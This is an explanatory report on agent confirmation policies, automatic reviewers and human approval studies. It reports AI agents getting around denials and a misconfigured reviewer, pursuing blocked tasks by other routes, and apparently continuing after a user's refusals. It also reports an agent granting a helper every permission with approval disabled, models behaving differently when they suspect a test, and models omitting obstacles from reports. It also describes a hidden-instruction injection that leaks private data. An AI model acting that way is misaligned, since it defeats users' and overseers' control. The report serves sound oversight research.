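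1. For recall, OpenAI took records of its employees' agents at work and had GPT-6 Astra edit them so that one action was no longer allowed. An edit might delete the part of the user's message that gave permission. This produced 30 cases in each of six categories, including payments, destructive actions and unauthorized messages.
2. For the cost of caution, OpenAI replayed 5,000 unedited requests from employees' use and counted how many Auto-review denied.

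A reviewer could not pass by rejecting every payment, because it would do well on the edited payments but badly on the ordinary requests. The denial rate is only a rough measure of needless intervention, since some of the 5,000 actions may have deserved a denial.

OpenAI says the reviewer's recall was generally good, but slightly weaker when it was unclear whether the user had authorized the action. The edited cases were often borderline by design, so OpenAI did not expect any reviewer to catch them all. Ambiguous permission is also common in ordinary use. For example, a user who writes "sort out the train for Friday" may or may not have approved a purchase.

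### The same tasks with and without a policy

The GPT-6 Astra card reports how often agents did something the user had not authorized, but it has no separate section on confirmations. The tests used workplace applications for email, messaging, web browsing, project management and sales. The tasks had ambiguous instructions, complex permissions and easily confused items, but each could be completed safely. OpenAI ran the models once without the confirmation policy and once with it.

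| Unwanted outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorized external message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Data sent where it should not go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

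Only the policy changes between the two runs, so comparing them shows the effect of telling a model when to ask better than a recall score does. The policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's unauthorized transactions by about four fifths. The smaller models improved similarly, with Terra's rate falling from 24.6% to 4.6% and Luna's from 33.5% to 5.3%.

The policy helped less with messages, where GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell by about a third. A payment usually has one final button that the policy can specify. Messages are more varied, and an agent may treat the user's instruction as already giving permission to send them.

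GPT-6 Astra made fewer unauthorized transactions without the policy than GPT-5.6 Sol did with it. OpenAI trained Astra to take care with consequential actions, and most of its improvement over Sol seems to come from that training or from a better understanding of the task. Adding the policy lowered Astra's overall rate only from 3.4% to 3.0%. OpenAI does not report the number of tasks, so changes this small, including the slight rise in data sent to the wrong place, could be due to chance.

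GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.98 for confirming financial transactions in July, but in these tests it still had a 7.4% rate of unauthorized transactions with the policy in place. The two figures measure different things, and OpenAI chose the workplace tasks to be difficult. However, the difficulty came from ambiguous instructions and similar-looking items, which are common in ordinary offices. The 0.98 is probably a fair guide to how the model handles an explicit request to buy something from one shop, but a poor guide to how it handles "pay the outstanding invoices".

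An agent that pays the right invoice without asking passes an outcome test because it caused no harm, even though it failed to ask before a critical action. When the agent does ask, the outcome depends on the answer, and OpenAI does not explain how its simulated user responded. A simulated user who always gave the correct answer would make confirmation look more effective than it is with real people.

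### Refusals and missing answers

Asking helps only if the agent waits for the answer and accepts it. One of OpenAI's tests begins just after Auto-review has denied an action. The agent passes if it stops or finds a safer alternative, and fails if it attempts a similar action or tries to get around the reviewer.

In a test by OpenAI, another model refused an agent's action and explicitly told it not to try similar ones. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 5% of runs, mostly by repeating nearly the same command. In 0.3% of runs, it exploited gaps in a badly configured reviewer. GPT-6 Astra attempted neither, and it could not have practised on the test because OpenAI built it after Astra's training had finished. These results may not apply when a user clicks "reject" without giving a reason, because the agent then has to guess more about what was wrong.

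Agents were worse at respecting obstacles in their environment, such as an "access denied" error. Under conditional automation, such an obstacle is a natural point to return control to the user. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for another way to complete the task in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. Most of these situations had low stakes, and OpenAI ran the tests without its products' additional safeguards.

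The UK government's AI Security Institute found a different problem when it tested Astra for OpenAI. It ran the model through simulated cybersecurity exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra often (81%) asked the user for permission to take certain actions, but it sometimes (27%) went ahead after receiving only automated messages. In some of those cases, its reasoning shows that it had recognised the messages as automated. OpenAI's summary does not make clear whether the 27% is a share of all runs or only of those in which Astra asked for permission.

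A recall test would count such a run as a success because the agent asked. The result is therefore a reason to prefer enforced pauses to requested ones, although it has limits. Hacking exercises are very different from online shopping, and Astra often suspected that the environment was simulated, which may have made it less careful.

### Replayed work and awareness of testing

To avoid using invented tasks, OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks from its own employees' use of Codex. It kept each conversation up to the last turn and had GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra continue from there, while a language model simulated the tools' responses. Another model graded the severity of their behavior from 0 to 4. Level 3 is behavior that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking for approval.

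Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above, or one in about 1,600 tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol received 73, or one in about 740. These rates are far lower than those in the workplace tests, as expected, because most ordinary tasks contain no trap. The flags also cover more than failures to ask the user. For example, hiding an action from security controls counts as level 3.

In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to set up a helper that would run every hour, fix failing code checks, and merge the results when certain conditions were met. Astra gave the helper every available permission in the company's chat, code and task systems, turned off approval for individual actions, and put it into service without asking. Turning off approval removed all later approval requests at once, though it may look like routine configuration.

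In 9.6% of the replayed tasks, Astra's reasoning indicated that it thought it might be in a test, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Excluding tasks in which either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer level 3 flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. That is somewhat reassuring, but a model can suspect a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

Awareness of being tested was much more common in artificial settings. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception, found this awareness in 41% to 51% of Astra's runs, depending on the reasoning effort. It concluded that low rates of misbehavior in its tests were not substantial evidence about how the model would otherwise behave. The same applies to tests of confirmations, since an agent that suspects a test may ask for confirmation more readily than it would at a real checkout.

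Newer models still have this problem. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes findings from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026). Both new models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests of agentic work, but GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing that it was being tested. Both were also more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. If they do the same when asking for approval, the user will be deciding on incomplete information.

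### Agents that keep running

Most of these tests end after one task. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced "dots", agents based on GPT-6 Astra that run continuously, each with its own cloud computer and browser. OpenAI tested whether dots keep track of what they are allowed to do as circumstances change.

In 49 episodes, OpenAI changed something partway through a task, for instance by withdrawing a permission. The agents responded correctly in 45, including all 17 in which the permission changed explicitly. OpenAI said the limits in the other four were somewhat ambiguous. In another test, OpenAI gave the agents misleading hints that encouraged inappropriate actions, and found no misaligned behavior in 151 tasks.

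Human testers found weaknesses in how the agents handled sensitive disclosures and how they asked for confirmation. In response, OpenAI changed the confirmation policy, which reduced the problems in the scenarios it retested, including some in which the user had told the agent never to ask permission.

Longer sequences were harder. OpenAI gave an agent an initial task, then five or ten related ones, and a final task in the same environment. What the agent was allowed to do often changed without the user mentioning it, so the agent had to work it out from business records and earlier decisions. No run led to a severe breach, but some included moderate violations, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one or editing a shared document.

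Those violations occurred in 8.6% of runs with five intermediate tasks and 19.7% of runs with ten. More tasks give more opportunities for a mistake, but if the risk per task were constant, going from seven tasks in total to twelve would raise the rate to only about 14%. OpenAI does not give the number of runs, so the rest of the increase may be due to chance. If it is real, the agents became less reliable at staying within the limits of their permission as the work went on, and a recall figure from single tasks would be too optimistic for an agent that someone leaves running for weeks.

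## Experiments on whether people catch the agent's mistakes

OpenAI's tests measure whether an agent asks the user for input. Researchers have also tested how well people respond, in experiments where participants supervise an agent or answer its requests without being told which actions are wrong.

### Watching an agent on manipulative websites

Some websites use manipulative designs called dark patterns, such as a pre-ticked box that consents to data sharing or an optional sign-up form that looks compulsory. For *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), Tang, Chen and colleagues built 16 imitation shopping, social media and video sites, each containing one dark pattern, and gave six agents an ordinary task on every site.

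The agents often avoided a trap without noticing it, for instance by picking the first item with a reasonable price. When they noticed one, they sometimes continued anyway. Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3 both noticed that a box for sharing information was already ticked and left it ticked. Operator did best, avoiding 11 of the 16 traps and stopping to ask the user about the other five.

Next, 22 people each did eight of the tasks alone and supervised Operator on the other eight by watching recordings of it, which they could pause. Letting the video play counted as approval, and skipping the task counted as disagreement. The table lists the five designs that had made Operator stop and ask when the researchers tested it on its own.

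| Manipulative design | Avoided by people alone | Avoided by people supervising Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful settings selected in advance | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | 46% | 82% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25% | 50% |
| Sign-up form that looks compulsory | 40% | 25% |
| Relevant information in disguise | 20% | 33% |
| Average of the other 11 designs | 90% | 98% |

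Supervision helped with 10 of the 16 designs, made no difference to four and had worse results on two (the sign-up form and misleading claims about what other people had chosen). Each percentage is based on about 11 people, so each of the two worse results reflects a difference of one or two participants.

Supervisors had the most trouble with the five designs that Operator had recognized as needing a person, avoiding only 54% of them on average. Operator probably accounts for some of the improvement over people working alone, because it was good at avoiding the other traps by itself. Participants also avoided traps by being cautious in general, often ending a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them.

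Supervisors tended to check only what the agent had on screen. They reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when they worked alone. The difference is small, but the interviews support it. Four participants said they paid attention only to the product Operator selected, and two inspected only the tab it opened, although other tabs had alternatives. Displaying the agent's written plan beside its live actions made this worse. Eight people described switching between the two, and 13 had to guess why the agent made a choice.

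Participants also felt they had less control. They were happy to let the agent search and type, but they wanted to choose the product themselves. Operator asked before placing an order, but by then it had already picked one of several acceptable items. One participant would have preferred to see the top three choices first. This is a drawback of OpenAI's advice to do as much work as possible before asking, because the user gets exact details only about the option the agent has chosen.

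A mistake is also harder to catch when nothing looks wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people did programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes produced faulty code. Participants readily found faults that made a check fail but often missed silent ones while feeling confident in the result. A checkout page with shoes in the wrong size would also be a silent fault, because it looks like a correct one.

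### Approving every action or setting rules first

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three ways of giving permission. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised an assistant through the same simulated day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 actions, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, meaning actions nobody had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, permanently deleting an old timesheet and reading private messages.

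One group approved or denied every action. In the second group, a language model let some actions through and referred the rest to the participants. The third group first set a standing rule (allow, ask or never) for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information.

| Arrangement | People | Requests per person | Overreach blocked | Average time spent |
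|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 18.0 | 60% | 142 seconds |
| Model decides when to ask | 44 | 10.0 | 54% | 120 seconds |
| Standing rules | 35 | 10.9 | 40% | 129 seconds |

Approving every action stopped the most overreach, but it also led people to block about 6% of the required actions, compared with 3% when the model decided when to ask. In the standing-rules condition, rules set to "never" blocked 11 of 385 required actions (about 3%), and users may have denied others when asked.

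For the first two groups, the share of overreach blocked is also the catch rate, because every participant was asked about all seven overreach actions. Both rates may slightly understate how well people catch mistakes, since some overreach was arguably helpful. For example, most people let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight. Without that action, the catch rates are 68% and 60%, so people still approved about a third or more of the remaining actions, none of which they had requested.

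The standing rules did poorly mainly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. They then approved 67% of the overreach actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group asked to approve every action and 46% in the group with the model. Part of this gap could be a selection effect, since the people most opposed to an action may have chosen "never" and so received no request. But that cannot explain the whole result, because the standing rules blocked less overreach even with those automatic refusals included.

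Yan could not determine why people approved more. Setting a rule may have felt like a precaution in itself, although an "ask" rule prevents an action only if the user says no. Before the simulated day, participants had said whether an assistant should ever take certain actions. Of the 35 people with standing rules, 17 later approved at least one action they had said it should never take. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control.

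The comparison has some weaknesses. Only the difference between standing rules and approving everything was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan also recruited extra people for the standing-rules group after random assignment had ended, though the gap was similar among the 94 people from the original sample. The four categories were broad, and a narrower rule such as "allow purchases under $40 that I asked for" might have worked better. But breadth was not the only problem, since only 10 of 35 people chose a "never" rule for private information, which would have blocked two overreach actions and no required ones.

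### Predicting what the user would say

If people rarely commit to rules, software might infer the rules from their past answers. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, tested this idea for access to personal data. They recruited 205 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each participant read descriptions of tasks, such as booking a flight, for a future assistant and answered 20 questions about which data it could share. The possible answers were always share, share this once, refuse this once and never share. In five questions, the assistant also asked for data that the task did not need.

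Participants shared too much considerably more often than they shared too little. They shared unneeded data 78% of the time when they believed it was necessary, and 38% of the time when they correctly judged it unnecessary. They did this even though every question included a warning that the assistant might collect unnecessary data, and the study had begun with questions about privacy, which tend to make people more careful.

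Some of this sharing was harmless. For example, people often gave away the name of their online workspace. They were more careful with data they recognized as sensitive, and withheld their social security number in 46% of cases, even when the task required it.

Wu and colleagues combined two methods to predict people's decisions. One gave a language model the person's earlier answers and some background, such as age and attitude to privacy. The other found people with similar answers and used their decisions, as a film recommendation service does. The combined system was right 85.1% of the time overall, and 94.4% of the time on the quarter of cases where its confidence was highest.

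These figures look less impressive given that 69% of the decisions in the test data were to share, so a program that always answered "share" would have scored 69%. The system scored only 66.9% without any of the person's earlier answers, and 77.7% with answers from one to four earlier tasks. The researchers also left out every "this once" answer, which probably removed many cases where people were undecided.

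The system was least accurate on payment details, at 59.1%, and most of those errors were refusals to share data that the person would have shared. A computer control agent that asked the user instead of refusing would make needless requests at checkout. The opposite error, sharing data that people wanted to withhold, is more dangerous. Overall, the system would have shared about 15% of that data.

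Even a perfect predictor would only reproduce the user's decisions. If someone habitually shares data a task does not need, the software will learn to share it too. Prediction can save the user time, but it does not raise the catch rate.

### Harmless steps that complete a forbidden sequence

Sometimes an agent's permission request does not contain the information the user needs to judge it. Suppose a user tells an agent to check supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The request looks harmless because the user has approved this recipient, the agent is allowed to send email, and the file name is unremarkable. But approving it would send the auditor the raw rows, which the user wanted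 to keep private.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) calls this a cumulative authorization failure. The earlier example, in which an agent moved a salary spreadsheet into a shared folder, is another case. To recognize the problem, the user has to connect the current step with a restriction and with something the agent did several steps earlier.

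The researchers tested whether a better approval screen helps people make that connection. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four screens:

1. A short description of the action.
2. The description with the exact details, such as the file and the recipient.
3. The same details with the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done, in order of time.
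4. The same facts as the third screen, organized around the consequence. The relevant steps were highlighted, and a sentence explained their combined effect, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows.

The fourth screen did not tell people whether the action broke their instructions. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half about legitimate requests and half about unsafe ones, for a total of 960. Some unsafe requests were obvious from the action alone, and others only from the sequence.

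| Screen | Unsafe requests rejected | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 56.7% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Instructions and full log | 67.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Combined consequence | 75.8% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

When the prompt was the usual short description, people approved more than half of the unsafe requests. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information.

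It is less clear whether organizing the information around consequences helped. Compared with the full log, the consequence screen reduced unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. It also reduced approvals of legitimate requests by an estimated 1.7 points, with an interval from a reduction of 10.9 points to an increase of 7.5. The screen may have improved decisions on unsafe requests, but there is no sign that it improved decisions on legitimate ones. People decided about five seconds faster with it. On violations that depended on a chain of several steps, people approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with each screen.

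The sentence about the consequence was always correct in the experiment, but in a real product, software would have to write it. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records where each file's contents came from. When the agent creates a file, the file inherits the history of everything the agent used to make it, so report.csv keeps its link to the raw invoices. In a separate test, the monitor detected 107 of 120 violations. A user would get no warning about the violations it missed, and might trust the screen more because it usually shows a warning.

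The researchers also let the monitor block actions without asking anyone. Across 120 runs with malicious content, one agent did something unauthorized in six runs, down from 52, and another did so in seven, down from 58. Each agent completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks. With blocking on, the two agents succeeded in 13 of the 122 runs in which they attempted something unsafe, or about 11%, while people with the best screen approved 24% of unsafe requests. The two tests used different cases, so this is only a rough comparison, but it suggests that software should enforce a restriction as definite as "totals only" where it can. Blocking depends on complete records, however. When the monitor saw only some of the agent's actions and blocked whatever it could not judge, the agent completed just 77% of its legitimate tasks.

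### Whether better screens and fewer requests would help

The catch rates in these results may be low because the prompts are poor and too numerous. Designers could fix both problems.

The experiment with four versions of the screen gives this view some support, since the catch rate rose from 45% to 76%. The drawbacks look larger when mistakes are rare. If ten of 1,000 requests were unsafe, then at the rates in the table, the consequence screen would stop about three more mistakes than the short description, but people would also reject about 58 more legitimate requests and take nearly five more hours in total to decide. That could be worthwhile for bank transfers but hardly for cookie banners, so a detailed screen makes most sense for the few requests with high stakes.

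A better screen can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies with 12 people each on Magentic-UI, the Microsoft prototype with the ActionGuard. In the first study, participants used the existing screen, which showed a long record of the agent's steps. They and the agent got 10 of 12 attempts wrong on a question about the price of annual aquarium passes. On an easier task, ordering a pizza, one person believed the agent's report that it had put three items in the basket, when there were two.

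The researchers then tried three kinds of summary and used what they learned to build a new screen, which showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors about 0.65 standard deviations faster with it, but their accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident than before that the agent was right. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. With 12 people, the study could have missed a modest gain in accuracy. Also, participants in the final study checked answers to questions, which is not quite the same as approving an action.

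Yan's experiment partly tests whether fewer requests make people more careful. The model that decided when to ask cut requests from 18 to ten and still asked about all the overreach, yet the catch rate was no higher (54% compared with 60%, a difference that could be due to chance). The eight extra requests took people about 22 seconds in total, and the session lasted around 11 minutes, which is probably too short for approval fatigue to develop. The result shows that removing easy requests does not make people more careful straight away, but it is weak evidence about people who have used an agent for months.

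All of these experiments had simulated stakes. Participants used invented personal details, watched recordings or judged written scenarios, and nobody lost money by approving a mistake. People might be more careful with their own bank accounts. The samples were also mostly small and made up of volunteers or paid online participants.

However, people might also be less careful in everyday use, because the experiments contained many mistakes. Half of the requests in the study of four screens were unsafe. In Yan's study, 39% of the requests concerned overreach when people had to approve every action, and 70% did when the model chose what to ask. An ordinary user may see dozens of correct requests for each wrong one, and Bainbridge's work on industrial operators suggests that attention fades when problems are that rare. The catch rates of roughly 45% to 75% are therefore more useful for comparing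 designs than for predicting how many mistakes people would catch in everyday use.

### Acting first and undoing later

An agent could also carry out an action immediately and let the user reverse it. This saves the user from approving correct actions, which are the great majority. Yan suggests giving the user a short countdown to cancel reversible actions.

*Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support* (You and Zhou, 2026) compared three versions of a system that recognizes medicines and records when someone takes them. In the first, the user confirmed each entry before the system saved it. In the second, the system saved the entry and offered an undo button. The third was fully automatic, with neither confirmation nor undo. Participants tried all three with placebo or empty containers in a routine case, a case where the medication was late, and one where they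 picked up the wrong medicine.

Of the 53 participants, 32 completed all three versions. Undo was the first choice of 17, confirmation of 12 and full automation of three. The difference between undo and confirmation was not statistically significant, but people clearly preferred both to full automation. On a five-point scale of interruption, undo scored 3.3, confirmation 3.1 and full automation 2.6. Undo may have felt no less intrusive than confirmation because a message offering to undo something also demands attention.

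Preferences varied with people's abilities. In interviews with 11 older adults, five favored full automation, some because poor memory or difficulty with small screens made repeated confirmations a burden. Several of the five still wanted to confirm exceptions, such as a change of prescription. Other participants wanted to control every entry because they worried about where the data went.

The study measured what people liked, not how many wrong entries they corrected, so it cannot show whether undo or confirmation helps people catch more mistakes. Undo gives users more time to notice a mistake, but they still have to notice it. If they do nothing, the mistake stays in place, whereas an action awaiting confirmation is not carried out.

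The setting applies only partly to computer control agents. An entry in a medication log is a private record that the user can correct without consequences, much like an email label or a file name, although the user can't undo taking the pill itself. You and Zhou recommend explicit confirmation for rare actions with severe consequences, and undo or review for routine actions that matter.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets out three conditions for undoing an action completely. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever is undoing the action must be able to restore that state without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. A sent email fails the last condition even if the sender can delete it from the recipient's mailbox, because the recipient may have read it.

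Undoing an action can also cause new damage. In one test, the agent edited a file and another person then added a paragraph. Restoring the saved copy removed both the agent's edit and the new paragraph. A method that compared the versions could keep the new paragraph, but when the agent and the person had changed the same passage, someone had to resolve the conflict.

To see how often an agent's actions can be undone, Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 commands that agents can use in various services. Of the 203 that change something, they put only 31 in the class that allows exact restoration and 115 in the least reversible class. The ratings are drafts, and only about half stayed the same when one of the researchers reviewed a sample with the help of AI. The commands also weren't sampled from what people click on in a browser.

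They then replayed 1,209 recorded runs of an agent doing ordinary work and counted how many approval requests different rules would have produced. A simple rule that separated reading from writing produced 1,895. A rule based on reversibility, which also checked for data leaving the system, produced 1,904. Saving a copy of certain private files before the agent added to them, so that it could skip the request, reduced the second total by one, to 1,903.

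## Evidence from everyday use: usage data, interviews and incidents

The experiments in the previous section had simulated stakes and far more mistakes than users normally encounter. In everyday use the stakes are real, but usually nobody has established which requests the user should have rejected.

Most of the available records come from coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which work mainly by running typed commands on the user's computer and click on screens much less than the agents described so far. Most of their users are programmers, who should be better than other people at judging what a command will do. Someone supervising a browser agent at a checkout gets simpler requests but may know less about what can go wrong, so they could catch more or fewer of the agent's mistakes than a programmer supervising a coding agent.

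### How often users approve requests

Claude Code originally asked by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic does not explain the difference.

An attentive user who wanted 97% of the agent's actions would approve 97% of them, so a high approval rate isn't by itself a sign of carelessness. Anthropic accepts that most requests probably concern safe, routine commands, but suspects that many users approve them by reflex. It points out that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts work. Users therefore do read some of what they are asked to approve, but they can reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the gap between rejecting 39% of plans and 3% of actions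 doesn't measure inattention.

Anthropic also tested whether people read the requests. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a custom test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. About 17% rejected it when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

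That rate is far below the 45% to 76% in the experiment with four approval screens, but half of the requests in that experiment were unsafe, while each session here had only one unsafe request. The low rate and the decline are consistent with approval fatigue, but there are reasons for caution. The testers were not working on their own projects, so a mistake would have done them little harm. Anthropic does not say whether it placed the dangerous request at random, and testers who reached 50 requests may have been less careful from the start. Anthropic also used the result to promote its own alternative to manual approval.

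Many users have stopped most of the permission requests. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that let the agent run certain commands without asking. Five percent allowed every command, and another 43% had rules that Anthropic considers essentially equivalent, such as allowing any Python program. If these are shares of all users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. At some point, 62% had switched off all requests or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with requests switched off. In those sessions, the user's catch rate hardly matters because the agent doesn't ask.

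Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the agent's work between one message from the user and the next.) Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

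This is plausible, but the data do not show that interruptions catch mistakes. About a third of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user had already received enough help. An interruption also comes too late for an action that takes effect at once, such as sending an email. People who reach 750 sessions may have trusted the product more to begin with, which may explain part of the difference.

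Claude also stopped on its own, and it asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35% of its stops it offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 11% it sought approval before an action. Anthropic warns that Claude may be stopping at the wrong moments. The data include the stops Claude made but not those it should have made but didn't, so they can't be used to estimate recall, the share of necessary stops it made.

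Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built with Claude. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude classified the actions, and Anthropic could not see everything its customers' systems did. If critical actions are about as rare as irreversible ones, the problem of rare events is worse than in the earlier example, where 2% of steps were critical.

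### Why developers introduced automatic review

Anthropic gives approval fatigue as the main reason for auto mode, in which a classifier makes most of the decisions users used to make. Users tired of approval requests could already run Claude Code in a sandbox (an isolated environment), but they had to configure it for each new ability. They could also turn off all requests, which was easy but left them unprotected.

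Auto mode works as follows:

1. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without a check. So do edits inside the project folder.
2. A fast classifier checks every other action and answers only yes or no. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
3. If it flags an action, a slower check reasons about the action in more detail.
4. If the slower check agrees, the program blocks the action and tells Claude to look for a safer way. Claude may also ask the user.
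5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

There is also a commercial reason, since an agent that rarely stops can work for hours. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026. In October, Anthropic announced the same change for most of its Claude apps.

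In an early test, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from Anthropic employees' sessions. But it missed about nine (17%) of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, it could treat a request to "clean up" a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. OpenAI found a similar weakness in its automatic reviewer, which did slightly worse when the user's permission was unclear.

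Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action, but few of the 1,053 testers did so. Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to the testers, including 800 that they had approved. The testers rejected six that auto mode would have allowed, so adding their check would have raised the number of commands stopped only from 937 to 943.

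However, clearly dangerous commands are easier for a classifier to catch than mistakes that depend on what the user wants. Booking a ticket for Saturday, for example, is a mistake only if the user wanted another day. If the user never mentioned the day, no classifier can catch the mistake, but the user might still notice it.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, and Anthropic advises them to review high-stakes changes personally, so the manual sessions may have involved riskier work. The percentages apply only to flagged sessions, so they are weak evidence of how often harm occurs overall.

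OpenAI faced the same problem with Codex. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions by agents inside the company:

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval | 9,280 |
| Left the sandbox, and Auto-review approved | 713 |
| Auto-review denied, and Codex found a safer way | 4 |
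| Auto-review denied, and Codex asked the user | 3 |

Under manual approval, the agent would have asked the user 720 times. With Auto-review, it asked three times.

Before Auto-review, some frustrated users gave Codex full access to their computers, and others wrote overly broad rules. A sizable minority inside OpenAI allowed every command that began with "python". One settings file always allowed Codex to start a second Codex with checks switched off.

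Trębacz and colleagues do not report how often users rejected requests, so there is no OpenAI figure to compare with Anthropic's 97%. When they ran Auto-review on requests that users had approved, it approved 99.1% of them. This suggests it would rarely block actions that users would approve, but users may approve almost anything, so agreement with them is weak evidence of good judgement.

### How practitioners decide what to allow

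Usage data record what people clicked but not why. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions.

Of those 107, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% that they skim them and 21% that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The participants were volunteers, recruited partly through social media, and people may describe themselves as more careful than they are. The testers in Anthropic's experiment caught less than these answers would suggest.

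Practitioners were much more willing to allow some things than others:

| Request | Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | More likely to allow | 98% |
| Working in an isolated environment | More likely to allow | 82% |
| Deleting files | Less likely to allow | 69% |
| An action that does not fit the task | Less likely to allow | 67% |
| Access to sensitive data | Would never allow | 62% |
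| Access to email or other personal information | Would never allow | 59% |
| Full administrator rights | Would never allow | 56% |

The interviews suggest that people's decisions depended on the type of action, how much the agent could access, whether the step made sense for the task and whether they could undo it. One interviewee questioned an agent's reasons for deleting something and preferred to delete it personally, which counts as a takeover in this report. The refusal to share email is harder to maintain when an agent works in the user's own browser, where it may already be logged in to their mailbox.

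Someone who repeatedly approves the same kind of request does not necessarily trust the agent. One interviewee had worried about permissions but stopped caring after many similar requests. Another had three hours left to deliver a piece of work and read nothing. Others paid little attention because they relied on a sandbox to contain any damage. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn against software that treats past approvals as lasting preferences. The system described earlier that predicts people's data-sharing decisions would have this problem if it learned from tired users.

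An agent can also do more than the user asked without exceeding its permissions. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others as well. Another gave an agent full permission, and it sometimes added extra files and edited the project's introduction. A check based only on permissions would not have made either agent ask first, because the changes were permitted. Detecting such changes would require comparing each action with the task.

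A refusal can be ambiguous too. A user who clicks "deny" might mean "not with this command" or "don't do this at all", and the agent has to guess which. One interviewee denied several of Codex's requests while fixing a program. After a while Codex stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee felt that it had found a way around the refusals.

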